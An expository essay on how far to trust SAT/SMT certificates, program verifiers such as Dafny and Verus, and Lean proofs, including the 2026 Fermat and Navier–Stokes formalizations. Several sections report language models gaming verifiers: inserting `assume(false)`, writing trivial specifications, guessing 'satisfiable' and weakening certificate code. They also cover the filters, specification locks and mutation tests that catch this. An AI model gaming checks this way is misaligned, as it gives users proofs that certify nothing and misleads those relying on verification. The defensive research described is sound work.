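A solver's answer can be wrong even when a verifier accepts its certificate. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* (Paxian and Biere, 2026) reports failures in almost all of 43 tested MaxSAT solvers, which look for values that satisfy as many clauses as possible, or the clauses with the greatest total weight. In one case, the solver CGSS reported a solution as optimal and its own verifier accepted the certificate, but another solver found a better solution. This can happen if the verifier has a bug or if the certificate proves something weaker than the answer the solver prints.

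### SAT solvers evolved by AI

Certificates let people use a solver that nobody fully understands. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite five solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 rounds. Each new version had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas before it ran on harder ones with known answers. A program checked each "satisfiable" answer by substituting its values into the formula, and an external checker tested a DRAT certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. Only versions that passed could earn a reward for speed.

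Four versions failed these correctness tests, and 11 crashed on some formulas. In an earlier trial without written rules for the models, 7 of 20 rounds failed. For example, the models tried to stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable, and they weakened the code that writes certificates. These are the same kind of shortcut as DeepSeek-Prover-V2's `apply?` proofs, but here the checker caught them.

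In Yu and colleagues' own runs on the 2025 competition formulas, their best evolved solver solved 347, compared with 334 for the official winner. They report that no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. That doesn't prove the solver correct on other formulas, so a user still needs a certificate for each new "unsatisfiable" result.

### Why SMT solvers are harder to certify

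A SAT certificate needs only a few rules, because every step adds or deletes a clause. An SMT certificate also needs rules for arithmetic, strings and every other kind of data in the formula. SMT solvers typically simplify the formula before searching, and the certificate has to justify those simplifications too. Both the data-specific rules and the simplifications are known sources of solver bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) traces one wrong answer from Z3 to a missing rule for converting integers to strings, and another from CVC4, cvc5's predecessor, to a simplification that reused a variable.

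*LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) gives an example of a simplification that is easy to program and harder to certify. The formula describes a chain in which either x₁ = y₁ = x₂ or x₁ = z₁ = x₂, and likewise for x₂ and x₃, and so on, but the first and last x differ. A typical solver tries all 2ⁿ combinations of alternatives for n links. Both alternatives in the first link give x₁ = x₂, so a solver that adds the corresponding equation for every link finds the contradiction at once, but the certificate then has to prove each added equation.

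Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote all the code for Janota and Olšák's solver, devised this simplification after one prompt. It couldn't write the matching Lean proofs until they gave it a handwritten example. The finished solver handled 7,468 benchmark formulas, almost as many as Z3's 7,500. Lean confirmed only 285 of the solver's 4,169 attempted certificates, or about 7%. Most of the rest failed because Lean's automation couldn't complete a step or ran out of time. Janota and Olšák found no incorrect proofs, but users still have to trust the solver for the other 93% of these results.

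Established solvers do much better. *Lean-SMT* (2025) tested a Lean tactic on 21,595 certificates from cvc5, and the tactic reconstructed 15,271 (71%) as proofs for Lean's kernel. Ethos, a separate checker written in C++, accepted 98%. Ethos was usually faster, but its users have to trust its code, whereas the Lean tactic relies only on the kernel. Some cvc5 certificates also contain holes, which are steps without a justification. Both tools check all the other steps, but users have to trust the holes.

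Other solvers can use Alethe, a shared format for SMT certificates. *PICID* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, describes an Alethe proof as a list of assumptions from the original problem followed by steps. Each step names a rule and the earlier lines it uses, and the last step derives the empty clause. Isabelle can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle proofs, and Rocq can do the same for some of the rules. Carcara, a widely used checker for Alethe, is much smaller than a typical solver, but nobody has formally verified it.

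### How bv_decide uses a SAT certificate

Lean's tactic `bv_decide` proves facts about true-or-false values and fixed-width integers, such as the 64-bit numbers in a processor. It turns the negation of the goal into a SAT formula and passes the formula to CaDiCaL. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the goal holds, and CaDiCaL writes an LRAT certificate. A checker written in Lean then verifies the certificate.

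Lean has proofs that the translation is correct and that the checker accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A bug in CaDiCaL can therefore make the tactic fail, but can't make it prove something false. The weak point is that Lean compiles the checker and accepts its output, because real certificates are often too long for the kernel to process. Users have to trust the same kinds of code as with `native_decide`.

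Janota and Olšák's solver uses `bv_decide` for the last step of its Lean proofs. Each Lean file declares the formula's assumptions as axioms and then proves False, which shows that the assumptions contradict each other. Lean never reads the original SMT file, so if the solver copied an assumption incorrectly, Lean would check a proof about a different formula.

### From the formula to the theorem

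Every certificate covers only the formula that the solver received, so someone still has to show that the formula represents the original problem.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the positive integers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. Mathematicians used a SAT solver to show that this is impossible even for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Each number has a variable, which is true for red and false for blue, and each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, they are "3 or 4 or 5", which rules out three blues, and "not 3 or not 4 or not 5", which rules out three reds. If the program that writes the clauses had also included a false triple, such as 3, 4 and 6, the formula might have been unsatisfiable for the wrong reason, and its certificate would still have been valid. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*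 (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) notes that Luís Cruz-Filipe and coauthors have since verified the solution in Rocq, then called Coq.

Subercaseaux and colleagues verified a result for which the step from problem to formula is much less obvious. The result is that any set of 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, contains six that form a convex hexagon with no other point of the set inside. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher had proved this with a SAT solver, but they had only sketched why their formula represented the problem, and the sketch had gaps. For example, they never proved that their test for whether a point lies in a triangle agrees with the usual geometric definition.

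The formula has a variable for every three points, which is true if going from the first to the second to the third means turning left. It doesn't contain the points' coordinates, because there are infinitely many possibilities. The Lean proof establishes that these turns determine whether an empty hexagon exists. It also justifies considering only points in a standard arrangement, sorted from left to right, which makes the search feasible. Moves such as rotation and reflection can bring any set of points into this arrangement, and they either preserve every turn or reverse them all.

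Lean then has to prove only that any 30 points without an empty hexagon would give values satisfying the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such points exist. A missing clause therefore can't make the theorem wrong, although it may make the formula satisfiable, and then the method fails. An extra clause is dangerous because it might exclude a real arrangement of points. A satisfiable formula would not have proved that such points exist, since some combinations of turns don't correspond to any actual points.

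The team split the formula into 312,418 cases, which took CaDiCaL about three years of processor time to solve. cake_lpr checked each LRAT certificate as CaDiCaL produced it, so the team didn't have to store them all. Even with a valid certificate for every case, the proof would fail if the team had left a case out. They therefore built a second formula that would be satisfiable if any case was missing, and confirmed in 20 seconds that it was unsatisfiable.

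All of this checking took place outside Lean. Lean's kernel verified that the theorem holds if the formula is unsatisfiable, but it never received the certificates. Anyone who accepts the theorem must also trust cake_lpr and trust that the scripts passed it the right formulas.

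## Switching off the check in program verifiers

Engineers also use SMT solvers to verify ordinary software. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both turn a program into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver. They also let whoever writes the program, including a language model, mark a step as accepted without proof.

### How Dafny checks a loop

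A Dafny specification consists of preconditions (`requires`), which callers must satisfy, and postconditions (`ensures`), which the code must then guarantee. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a method like this one as an example. It returns the first position of x in an array, or the array's length if x doesn't occur. The type `nat` contains the natural numbers, and `x !in a[..i]` means that x is not among the elements before position i:

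```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: nat)
  ensures i <= a.Length
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x
  ensures x !in a[..i]
{
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant i <= a.Length
    invariant x !in a[..i]
  {
    if a[i] == x { return; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines marked `invariant` are there for the verifier. Each is a claim that must be true every time the loop tests its condition. Dafny generates several proof obligations from the method:

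- **The invariants hold at the start.** Here i is 0, so there are no earlier elements to check.
- **Each round preserves them.** If the method doesn't return, a[i] isn't x, so i can increase by 1.
- **Every exit satisfies the postconditions.** The method returns early only when a[i] is x. Otherwise the loop ends with i equal to the array's length, and by the second invariant no element is x.
- **The code is safe and terminates.** The method never reads outside the array, and the distance from i to the end shrinks in every round.

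For each obligation, the SMT solver searches for values that violate it. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the obligation holds for arrays of every length, provided the solver has no bug of the kind described earlier. A correct program can still fail verification. For example, Dafny couldn't prove the third postcondition without the second invariant. Writing such annotations is usually the hard part, and where a shortcut is most tempting.

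### An assumption and a missing line

This version "verifies" against the same specification:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: nat)
  // same three postconditions as above
{
  i := 0;
  assume false;
}
```

The method always returns 0, which is wrong for the array [5, 7] and x = 7. Dafny still reports no failed obligation, because `assume` adds False to the solver's premises and any postcondition follows from False.

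The next version contains no assumption:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: nat)
  ensures i <= a.Length
  ensures x !in a[..i]
{
  i := 0;
}
```

It lacks the postcondition that a[i] is x. Returning 0 satisfies the two remaining postconditions, because position 0 is within bounds and has no positions before it. Dafny correctly verifies the method, although it is as useless as the previous one. If the last postcondition were missing instead, a method that always returned the array's length would pass.

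A text search can find `assume false`. It can't find a missing postcondition, so the two problems need different defences.

### Escape hatches and why they exist

Programmers need ways to skip a proof, at least temporarily. The table lists common ones, including those of F*, another verification language that relies on an SMT solver.

| Language | Feature | Effect | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
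| Dafny | `assume` | The solver takes a statement as true | Finding the step where a proof fails |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` | Marks an assumption or lemma as deliberately unproved | Stating facts about outside code |
| Dafny | Lemma without a body | Other proofs can use the lemma | Planning a long proof before filling in the details |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Dafny skips the proof of a method | Saving time while working on another method |
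| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | `assume` accepts one statement, `admit` everything after it | Debugging, unfinished proofs |
| Verus | `external_body` | Verus relies on a function's specification without checking its code | Calling libraries that Verus can't analyse |
| F* | `admit` | F* accepts the rest of a proof | Unfinished proofs |
| Lean | `partial` | A function needs no proof that it terminates | Programs that run until someone stops them |
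| Lean | `unsafe` | Code may break Lean's usual rules, but theorems can't rely on it | Fast low-level code |
| Lean | `extern` | The compiled program runs outside code, usually C | Speed, access to the operating system |

The Lean features separate the program that runs from the one the theorem describes, or leave part of the program's behaviour unproved, but they don't make a false theorem provable in the kernel. For example, a `partial` function that only calls itself can have the required type and never return. *SafeVerify* can reject such functions for this reason. Its documentation describes this both as a standard check and as an optional flag, so setting the flag is safer for users who depend on it.

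### Models that learn to use the hatches

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. The programs came from DafnyBench, a collection of 782 verified programs. Verus was new and had few examples to learn from, so the system added its own successful translations to the examples it gave the model in later rounds.

The team then repeated the process on 100 programs without its filters. At first only one translation contained `assume(false)`, which makes any Verus code pass. That translation became an example for later rounds, and soon the model used the line in every program. When the team blocked such statements, the model switched to trivial specifications and to a rarely used debugging feature that permits infinite loops. The model's weights never changed, so the shortcut spread only through the examples.

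With its three filters on, AlphaVerus translated about 45% of the 562 programs the team had selected. One filter searches for forbidden constructs. Another uses a language model to judge whether the translation still matches the Dafny original. The third, the "exploit model", tries to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program passes, the system discards the translation. The final collection contained 247 translated programs and 579 pairs of a specification and a trivial program that satisfied it.

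Even these filters let weak specifications through. *ExVerus* (2026), a paper on repairing Verus proofs, describes many tasks in the resulting data as trivial because their preconditions or postconditions are tautologies. Its team asked a language model about each task five times, took a majority vote, and kept 67 tasks.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on a larger scale. "Vericoding" is their word for writing both code and proof from a formal specification. Models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages in between. These are the success rates:

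| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,161 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean tasks include two earlier benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. At least one model solved 25% of VERINA's 189 tasks and 8% of CLEVER's 161. The original benchmarks also ask the model to write the specification, but Bursuc and colleagues supplied it.

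A script rejected answers that contained known bypasses, and the models couldn't edit the specifications. The team had also expected models to open a comment in one blank and close it in the next, which would comment out the specification between them, but no model did this.

### Correct proofs of weak specifications

Bursuc and colleagues then inspected successful answers by hand, five for each language and source, roughly 120 in all. They found no cheating that the script had missed, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from prose. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than the intended property.

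That share doesn't apply directly to the whole benchmark, because the sample gave a source with 62 tasks the same weight as one with several hundred. The sample also covered only successes. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably less common across all the tasks.

Training can make a model seek out such specifications. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 Dafny tasks. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. On 265 other tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

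To find out what the model had learned, the thesis examined its answers to five of those tasks. One, called Cowbell Packing, had a single postcondition, that the result is not negative. The model returned 0. Another task asked for the area of a farm, and its specification included a function that calculated the answer:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{
  a * b - a - b + 1
}
```

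The model simply called that function. This is a much milder problem than the cowbells, because the program gives the right answer, but the model still gets credit for work it didn't do. Bursuc and colleagues reduce such leaks by marking these functions as "ghost", which means that specifications can use them but running code can't.

The thesis also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. The program that returns 0 for Cowbell Packing does neither, so it would count as a strict success. The hack rate could therefore be zero even if many of the verified programs were useless.

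To clean the data, Claude Opus 4.5 then rated how faithful each specification was, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. Only 1,149 of 2,334 Dafny tasks passed. The filter also removed tasks that were too easy, so not all the rejected tasks were faulty. Among the tasks from the programming benchmark APPS, 196 of 677 passed.

The risk is greater if the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications. It gives no reward for `ensures true`, which any program satisfies, or for `requires false`, which makes the rest of the specification vacuous. Otherwise, according to the paper, a trivial specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model would learn to write trivial ones.

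Models can also change a specification when they have no obvious incentive to cheat. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested how well models annotate functions for VeriFast, another program verifier. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions and in 91% of the source code, while 31.4% of the functions verified. Some of the other 8% of conditions may have become stronger or simply different, so 8% isn't the rate at which models weakened them.

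### Bans, locks and tests

Banning constructs is easy, but a ban has to cover equivalent forms. A search for `assume false` misses `assume 1 == 2`, which has the same effect. Banning every assumption catches both but can also reject a legitimate assumption about outside code. Ma and colleagues therefore allow the constructs that a task's author wrote and reject any that the model adds.

They also lock the specification. Their program extracts it from the submitted file and requires an exact match with the original, so a stronger precondition fails as surely as a weaker postcondition. The reward makes both kinds of cheating unprofitable:

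| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Added assumption or admitted lemma | −2 or less |

Partial credit creates its own loophole, because a model could add obligations that are easy to prove, such as the invariant `true`. The system prevents this by counting the required obligations before the model starts. With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks that require both code and proof.

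Locking a specification does not make it correct, so the specification needs tests too. One test is to check whether it accepts specific right and wrong answers. For the array [5, 7] and x = 7, the full specification of `Find` accepts only the correct answer, 1, while the version with the missing line also accepts 0. This test takes little work, but it requires trusted answers and can miss gaps that affect other inputs. The exploit model in AlphaVerus does not require trusted answers, but it finds only gaps that a trivial program can exploit. Some Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark come with hidden unit tests, which check the finished program instead of the specification.

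Another test is to damage the program on purpose and check whether it still verifies. Suppose someone replaces the condition `a[i] == x` with `true` in the full version of `Find`, so that the method returns immediately on any nonempty array. Dafny rejects the damaged method because `a[0]` may not be `x`. Without the second postcondition, the damaged method still verifies, so the weaker specification doesn't depend on the comparison. This resembles the vacuity tests that hardware engineers use.

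Programmers call this mutation, and it also exposes skipped proofs. In the version with `assume false`, Dafny would still accept the program if someone changed `i := 0` to `i := 17`. The test needs no list of forbidden constructs, so it could catch one that nobody had thought to ban.

Mutation results still need interpretation. Replacing `i < a.Length` with `i != a.Length` doesn't change what `Find` does, so the new version should verify even if the specification is precise. The opposite error, where a weak specification looks strong, is harder to notice. Suppose the specification requires only that `i` lie within bounds, and someone changes `a[i] == x` to `a[i] != x`. Every result still satisfies the specification, but verification fails because the old invariant about earlier elements is no longer true. Mutation also can't detect a precise specification of the wrong task, such as finding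 the last position of `x` instead of the first.

### Code outside the proof

Even a strong specification covers only part of the code a user runs. Ma and colleagues measured this on SWE-Proof, a benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The model must first prove a small Python program that captures the required behaviour. The trained model did this on every held-out task.

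In a harder version, the model also had to repair the real project, but the verifier did not check the repair. The highest rate of complete proofs in any run was 89.9%, while at most 72.5% of repairs passed the project's hidden tests. So in the run with the most complete proofs, at least 17% of attempts had a complete proof but a failed repair.

The compression library lean-zip is a similar case in a single program. According to the slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it with Claude Code in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns exactly the original.

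The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in the verified program using an AI agent, a version of Claude. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent then used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105.8 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two problems outside it.

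One was a denial of service in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP file of 156 bytes can list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the listed size with the size of the file, and it crashed.

The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to about 23, so the runtime reserved that many bytes and could then write far more data than they could hold. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.28.1* (2026), both dated 14 April, record a fix that turns the overflow into an out-of-memory error.

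Some readers objected to the post's title. In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the user ctmnt pointed out that the author had found no errors in the proved code. Weissenbacher (2026) made the same point on Mastodon, although he thought one could call the crash a problem in the verified code, caused by a missing specification. The post also describes both bugs as outside the proofs, and compares its findings with those of earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations.

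The objection is correct, since nobody showed that a proved property of lean-zip was false. But the main theorem is narrower than "the library is correct". It applies to data that lean-zip itself compressed, not to files from unknown sources, and it doesn't limit memory use. The theorem alone would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged. The project's other proofs, about the compression format and checksums, are needed to rule that out.

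A proved size check in the archive reader would have prevented the crash and kept the reader from triggering the memory error. The error would have remained in the runtime, and any other Lean program that requested an array of that size could still have triggered it.

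## Whether only the statement is left to trust

People who recommend proof assistants often promise that once the kernel has accepted a proof, anyone who understands the formal statement can believe it without reading the proof.

Randy Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) examines this promise, opening with the example of an imaginary machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It separates the question of whether the file really contains a proof in the stated formal system, which a simple program can decide, from the question of whether the formal theorem means what people claim it means. No program can settle the second question, because the intended meaning isn't formal.

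### What lies beneath the statement

According to Lean's reference manual, a user who has run Comparator, Lean's strictest check, must still trust the logic, the kernel, Comparator's own code, the sandbox and the trusted copy of the statement. That list dates from when Comparator used only the official kernel. A user can now add nanoda as a second kernel, and can rerun everything on another machine to guard against hardware faults.

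Apart from the statement, these items are the same for every theorem. Every test of the kernel therefore benefits all later proofs, but someone has to read each new statement separately. This makes the promise roughly right about the extra work required for one more theorem proved in good faith. It is less reliable when a prover searches for weaknesses, as the false Collatz disproof showed.

In his master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), Mario Carneiro worked out how much the logic of Lean 3 itself assumes. Most mathematics rests on a list of axioms about sets called ZFC. Carneiro concludes that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent after adding, for every whole number n, the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. ZFC can't prove that they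 exist, but set theorists consider the assumption mild. The thesis relies on the claim about unique types whose published proof, as mentioned earlier, contained an error, so its argument needs either a corrected proof of that claim or a way to avoid using it.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader needs Lean's logic only to be consistent. If the theorem were false, some particular numbers would satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and Lean could prove that by arithmetic. Lean would then prove both the theorem and its negation. This argument doesn't work for the Navier–Stokes theorem, because no finite calculation can confirm that a fluid stays smooth forever. The reader must also believe that Lean's axioms are true of the real numbers, although mathematicians assume much the same when they read a proof on paper.

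### How much a reader has to read

A reader usually sees a statement as the proof assistant prints it, and the printed version can mislead. In *Pollack-inconsistency*, Freek Wiedijk (2012) calls a system Pollack-inconsistent if, roughly speaking, it can prove one statement and print it as a different, false one. He tested whether systems correctly read back the formulas they had printed, and many didn't. Rute's Lean theorem that displays as 1 + 0 = 0 is an example of a misleading printed statement. Comparator catches such cases, but a person still has to read the trusted copy of the statement.

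Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), argued that major formalizations need an independent audit and complained that the field had no accepted process for one. His main example was the Kepler conjecture. An auditor has to examine the final theorem and the definitions and axioms beneath it, so the work depends on the number of definitions.

Fermat's Last Theorem needs very few. Mathlib spreads the statement over three short definitions, which together amount to this:

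```
def FermatLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

A reader has to know what natural numbers, addition and powers are, and to notice that the three conditions exclude zero, unlike the faulty version shown earlier, which allowed it.

Other theorems use definitions that their own project introduced. A reader needs some of these and can ignore the rest, as in this version of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes:

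```
def Good (p : ℕ) : Prop := 2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

def candidate (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n.factorial + 1

theorem euclid (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Good p
```

The theorem's statement uses `Good`, so a mistake in its definition can change what the theorem means. Without the condition on divisors, the theorem would mean only that every number has a larger one that is at least 2. Suppose the proof, omitted here, takes a prime factor of `candidate n`, and `candidate` occurs nowhere else. If someone had mistakenly defined `candidate n` as `2 * n.factorial + 1`, either the proof would fail or the theorem would still be true.

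Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, turn this distinction into a tool. It draws a map of a project's theorems and definitions, and a part called Lean Compass picks out the ones that can change what a chosen theorem means. It starts from the statement and follows every definition mentioned there, including the contents of those definitions, but never follows a theorem's proof. Axioms always stay on the list. These are some of the results:

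| Theorem | Project items it depends on | Items left to read |
|---|---|---|
| A form of the prime number theorem (`MediumPNT`) | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| `forest_complement`, a step in the Carleson project | 885 | 105 |
| Existence of Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem in quantum field theory | 196 | 94 |

The counts include the theorem itself, so a reader of `MediumPNT` needs to read nothing else from the project. Carleson's theorem is much easier to review than one of the technical steps towards it. If each item independently had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 5% for Carleson's theorem and 65% for the technical step. The counts don't measure reading time, and one definition may take longer to read than ten others.

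They also leave out Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai treat as correct. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, asked whether a reader can blindly trust Mathlib's definitions. He suggested tracing them back to ones that many people use, or proving test theorems that only the intended definition could satisfy, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier Lean project, had done. He also proposed inspecting the main theorem and its definitions by hand in a separate file, which could serve as the trusted copy for SafeVerify.

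### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the proof that Pollack had imagined. Dozens of agents, running an internal version of its Claude model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's walk-through, the final proof contains 29,511 theorems. The proof uses only the three standard axioms and passed both Comparator and nanoda. Its statement matches the one that was already public in Mathlib.

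Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and ran Comparator himself, as he describes in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026). Compilation took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's, on a machine with 96 processor cores. The main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 up, and earlier work by other people covers the smaller ones. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to check that these cases fit together, because a gap between them would have left the theorem unproved.

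The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the best case for having only the statement left to trust. The statement is short, the people who wrote it had no part in the proof, and an outside expert repeated the check. Nobody has to read the definitions of Galois representations or modular forms to believe the final theorem. Someone who wants to reuse an intermediate result does have to read the definitions, because a theorem in the files may have a famous name but differ slightly from the result usually known by that name. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem and thinks the formalization adds essentially nothing to the mathematics. He sees the news as how quickly AI can now formalize thousands of pages of existing literature.

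### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's theorem has a longer statement, with more places for an error. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Navier–Stokes problem and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, there is some smooth starting motion and some smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever. C is about a fluid that fills all of space, and D is about one whose motion is periodic in space. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both C and D, for a fluid that starts at rest.

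The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats as an open question whether a blow-up under a force meets Clay's terms. Clay's official description allows a force in statements C and D, so a correct proof of either would meet them. But statements A and C can both be true, so it is still unknown whether a fluid can blow up without a force. The article also presents OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt, but OpenAI's stated reason is that it released the result to report on its models' progress.

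The formal statement must require the force to be smooth. A smooth solution can balance only a smooth force, so a force with a sudden jump would immediately rule out a smooth solution. A Lean statement that omitted this condition would be far easier to prove than the Millennium Problem. OpenAI reduced this risk by using the existing Formal Conjectures statement.

Two days after the announcement, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* described the proof as neither independently verified nor accepted by Clay. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Besides a correct proof, Clay's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians.

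OpenAI also published a paper with the proof in ordinary mathematics, and the Lean check gives much weaker support to that paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't always match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution by the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere the Lean proof uses a different inequality from the paper's and proves it by a different method.

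Neither mismatch is an error in the theorem, and Bastounis and his coauthors don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. The paper's stronger bound follows from a short argument. Solving the equation loses one power of the frequency and four extra derivatives gain four, which leaves three, enough for the series to converge in two dimensions.

But a mistake in the paper could survive in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel correctly accepted the theorem, but it had not checked the argument the user submitted.

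Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. That claim covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that comparing one paper with its Lean version is impossible. The comparison still takes experts a lot of time, and their two detailed examples cover only a small part of the proof.

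### The 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Readers need to check some more carefully than others. Some settle problems in FrontierMath Erdős, whose formal statements Bloom had already vetted. For the others with Lean proofs, a reader has to find out who wrote the Lean statement and whether anyone compared it with the manuscript. Lean's kernel has not checked the manuscripts without Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could contain errors.

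### Acceptance without understanding

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a proof alone doesn't make mathematicians believe a theorem. They become more confident in it as other people read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, use the result and find mistakes. The three were criticizing the formal verification of programs, because they thought its proofs were too long and dull for anyone to treat this way.

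Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, and that mathematicians don't decide this by vote. Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan were more conciliatory in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009). They agreed that proof is a social activity, but thought formal verification could support it.

Trust in the two famous proofs of 2026 depended on the kernel to different degrees. Mathematicians had studied and used Wiles's proof for three decades, so few of them needed a kernel check to believe Fermat's Last Theorem. The Navier–Stokes proof had no such history, and the kernel check was a large part of the early evidence for it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166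 pages. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

Their complaint is about what mathematicians want from a proof besides the answer, and it doesn't show that the theorem is doubtful. Researchers hoped that solving the problem would give them new tools for studying fluids, which a verdict of "accepted" doesn't provide.

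There is practical pressure to accept such verdicts anyway. Anthropic thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-generated results, though it expects them to accompany papers written for people and doesn't want them to replace human explanations. Buzzard expects formal proofs to make refereeing less painful and to expose papers that rely on unpublished results "known to the experts". He is also continuing his own Fermat project, partly because he promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof, whereas Anthropic formalized an older one.

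### Proposed standards for unsolved problems

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute warned that the Lean community wasn't ready for outsiders and AI systems claiming to have proved important theorems. He asked for clear guidance on what such a claim must include, thorough testing of Comparator, and agreed formal statements of open problems, preferably ones that need only Mathlib. He would not ban added axioms, since a proof may depend on an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust.

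Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and receive either congratulations or the first error. Buzzard doubted that guidance would reach the people who need it most, because they believe whatever their language model outputs. Others thought it would at least help honest authors. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on Erdős Problem 124, admitted that he had unknowingly posted proofs that used `native_decide`. He considered misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

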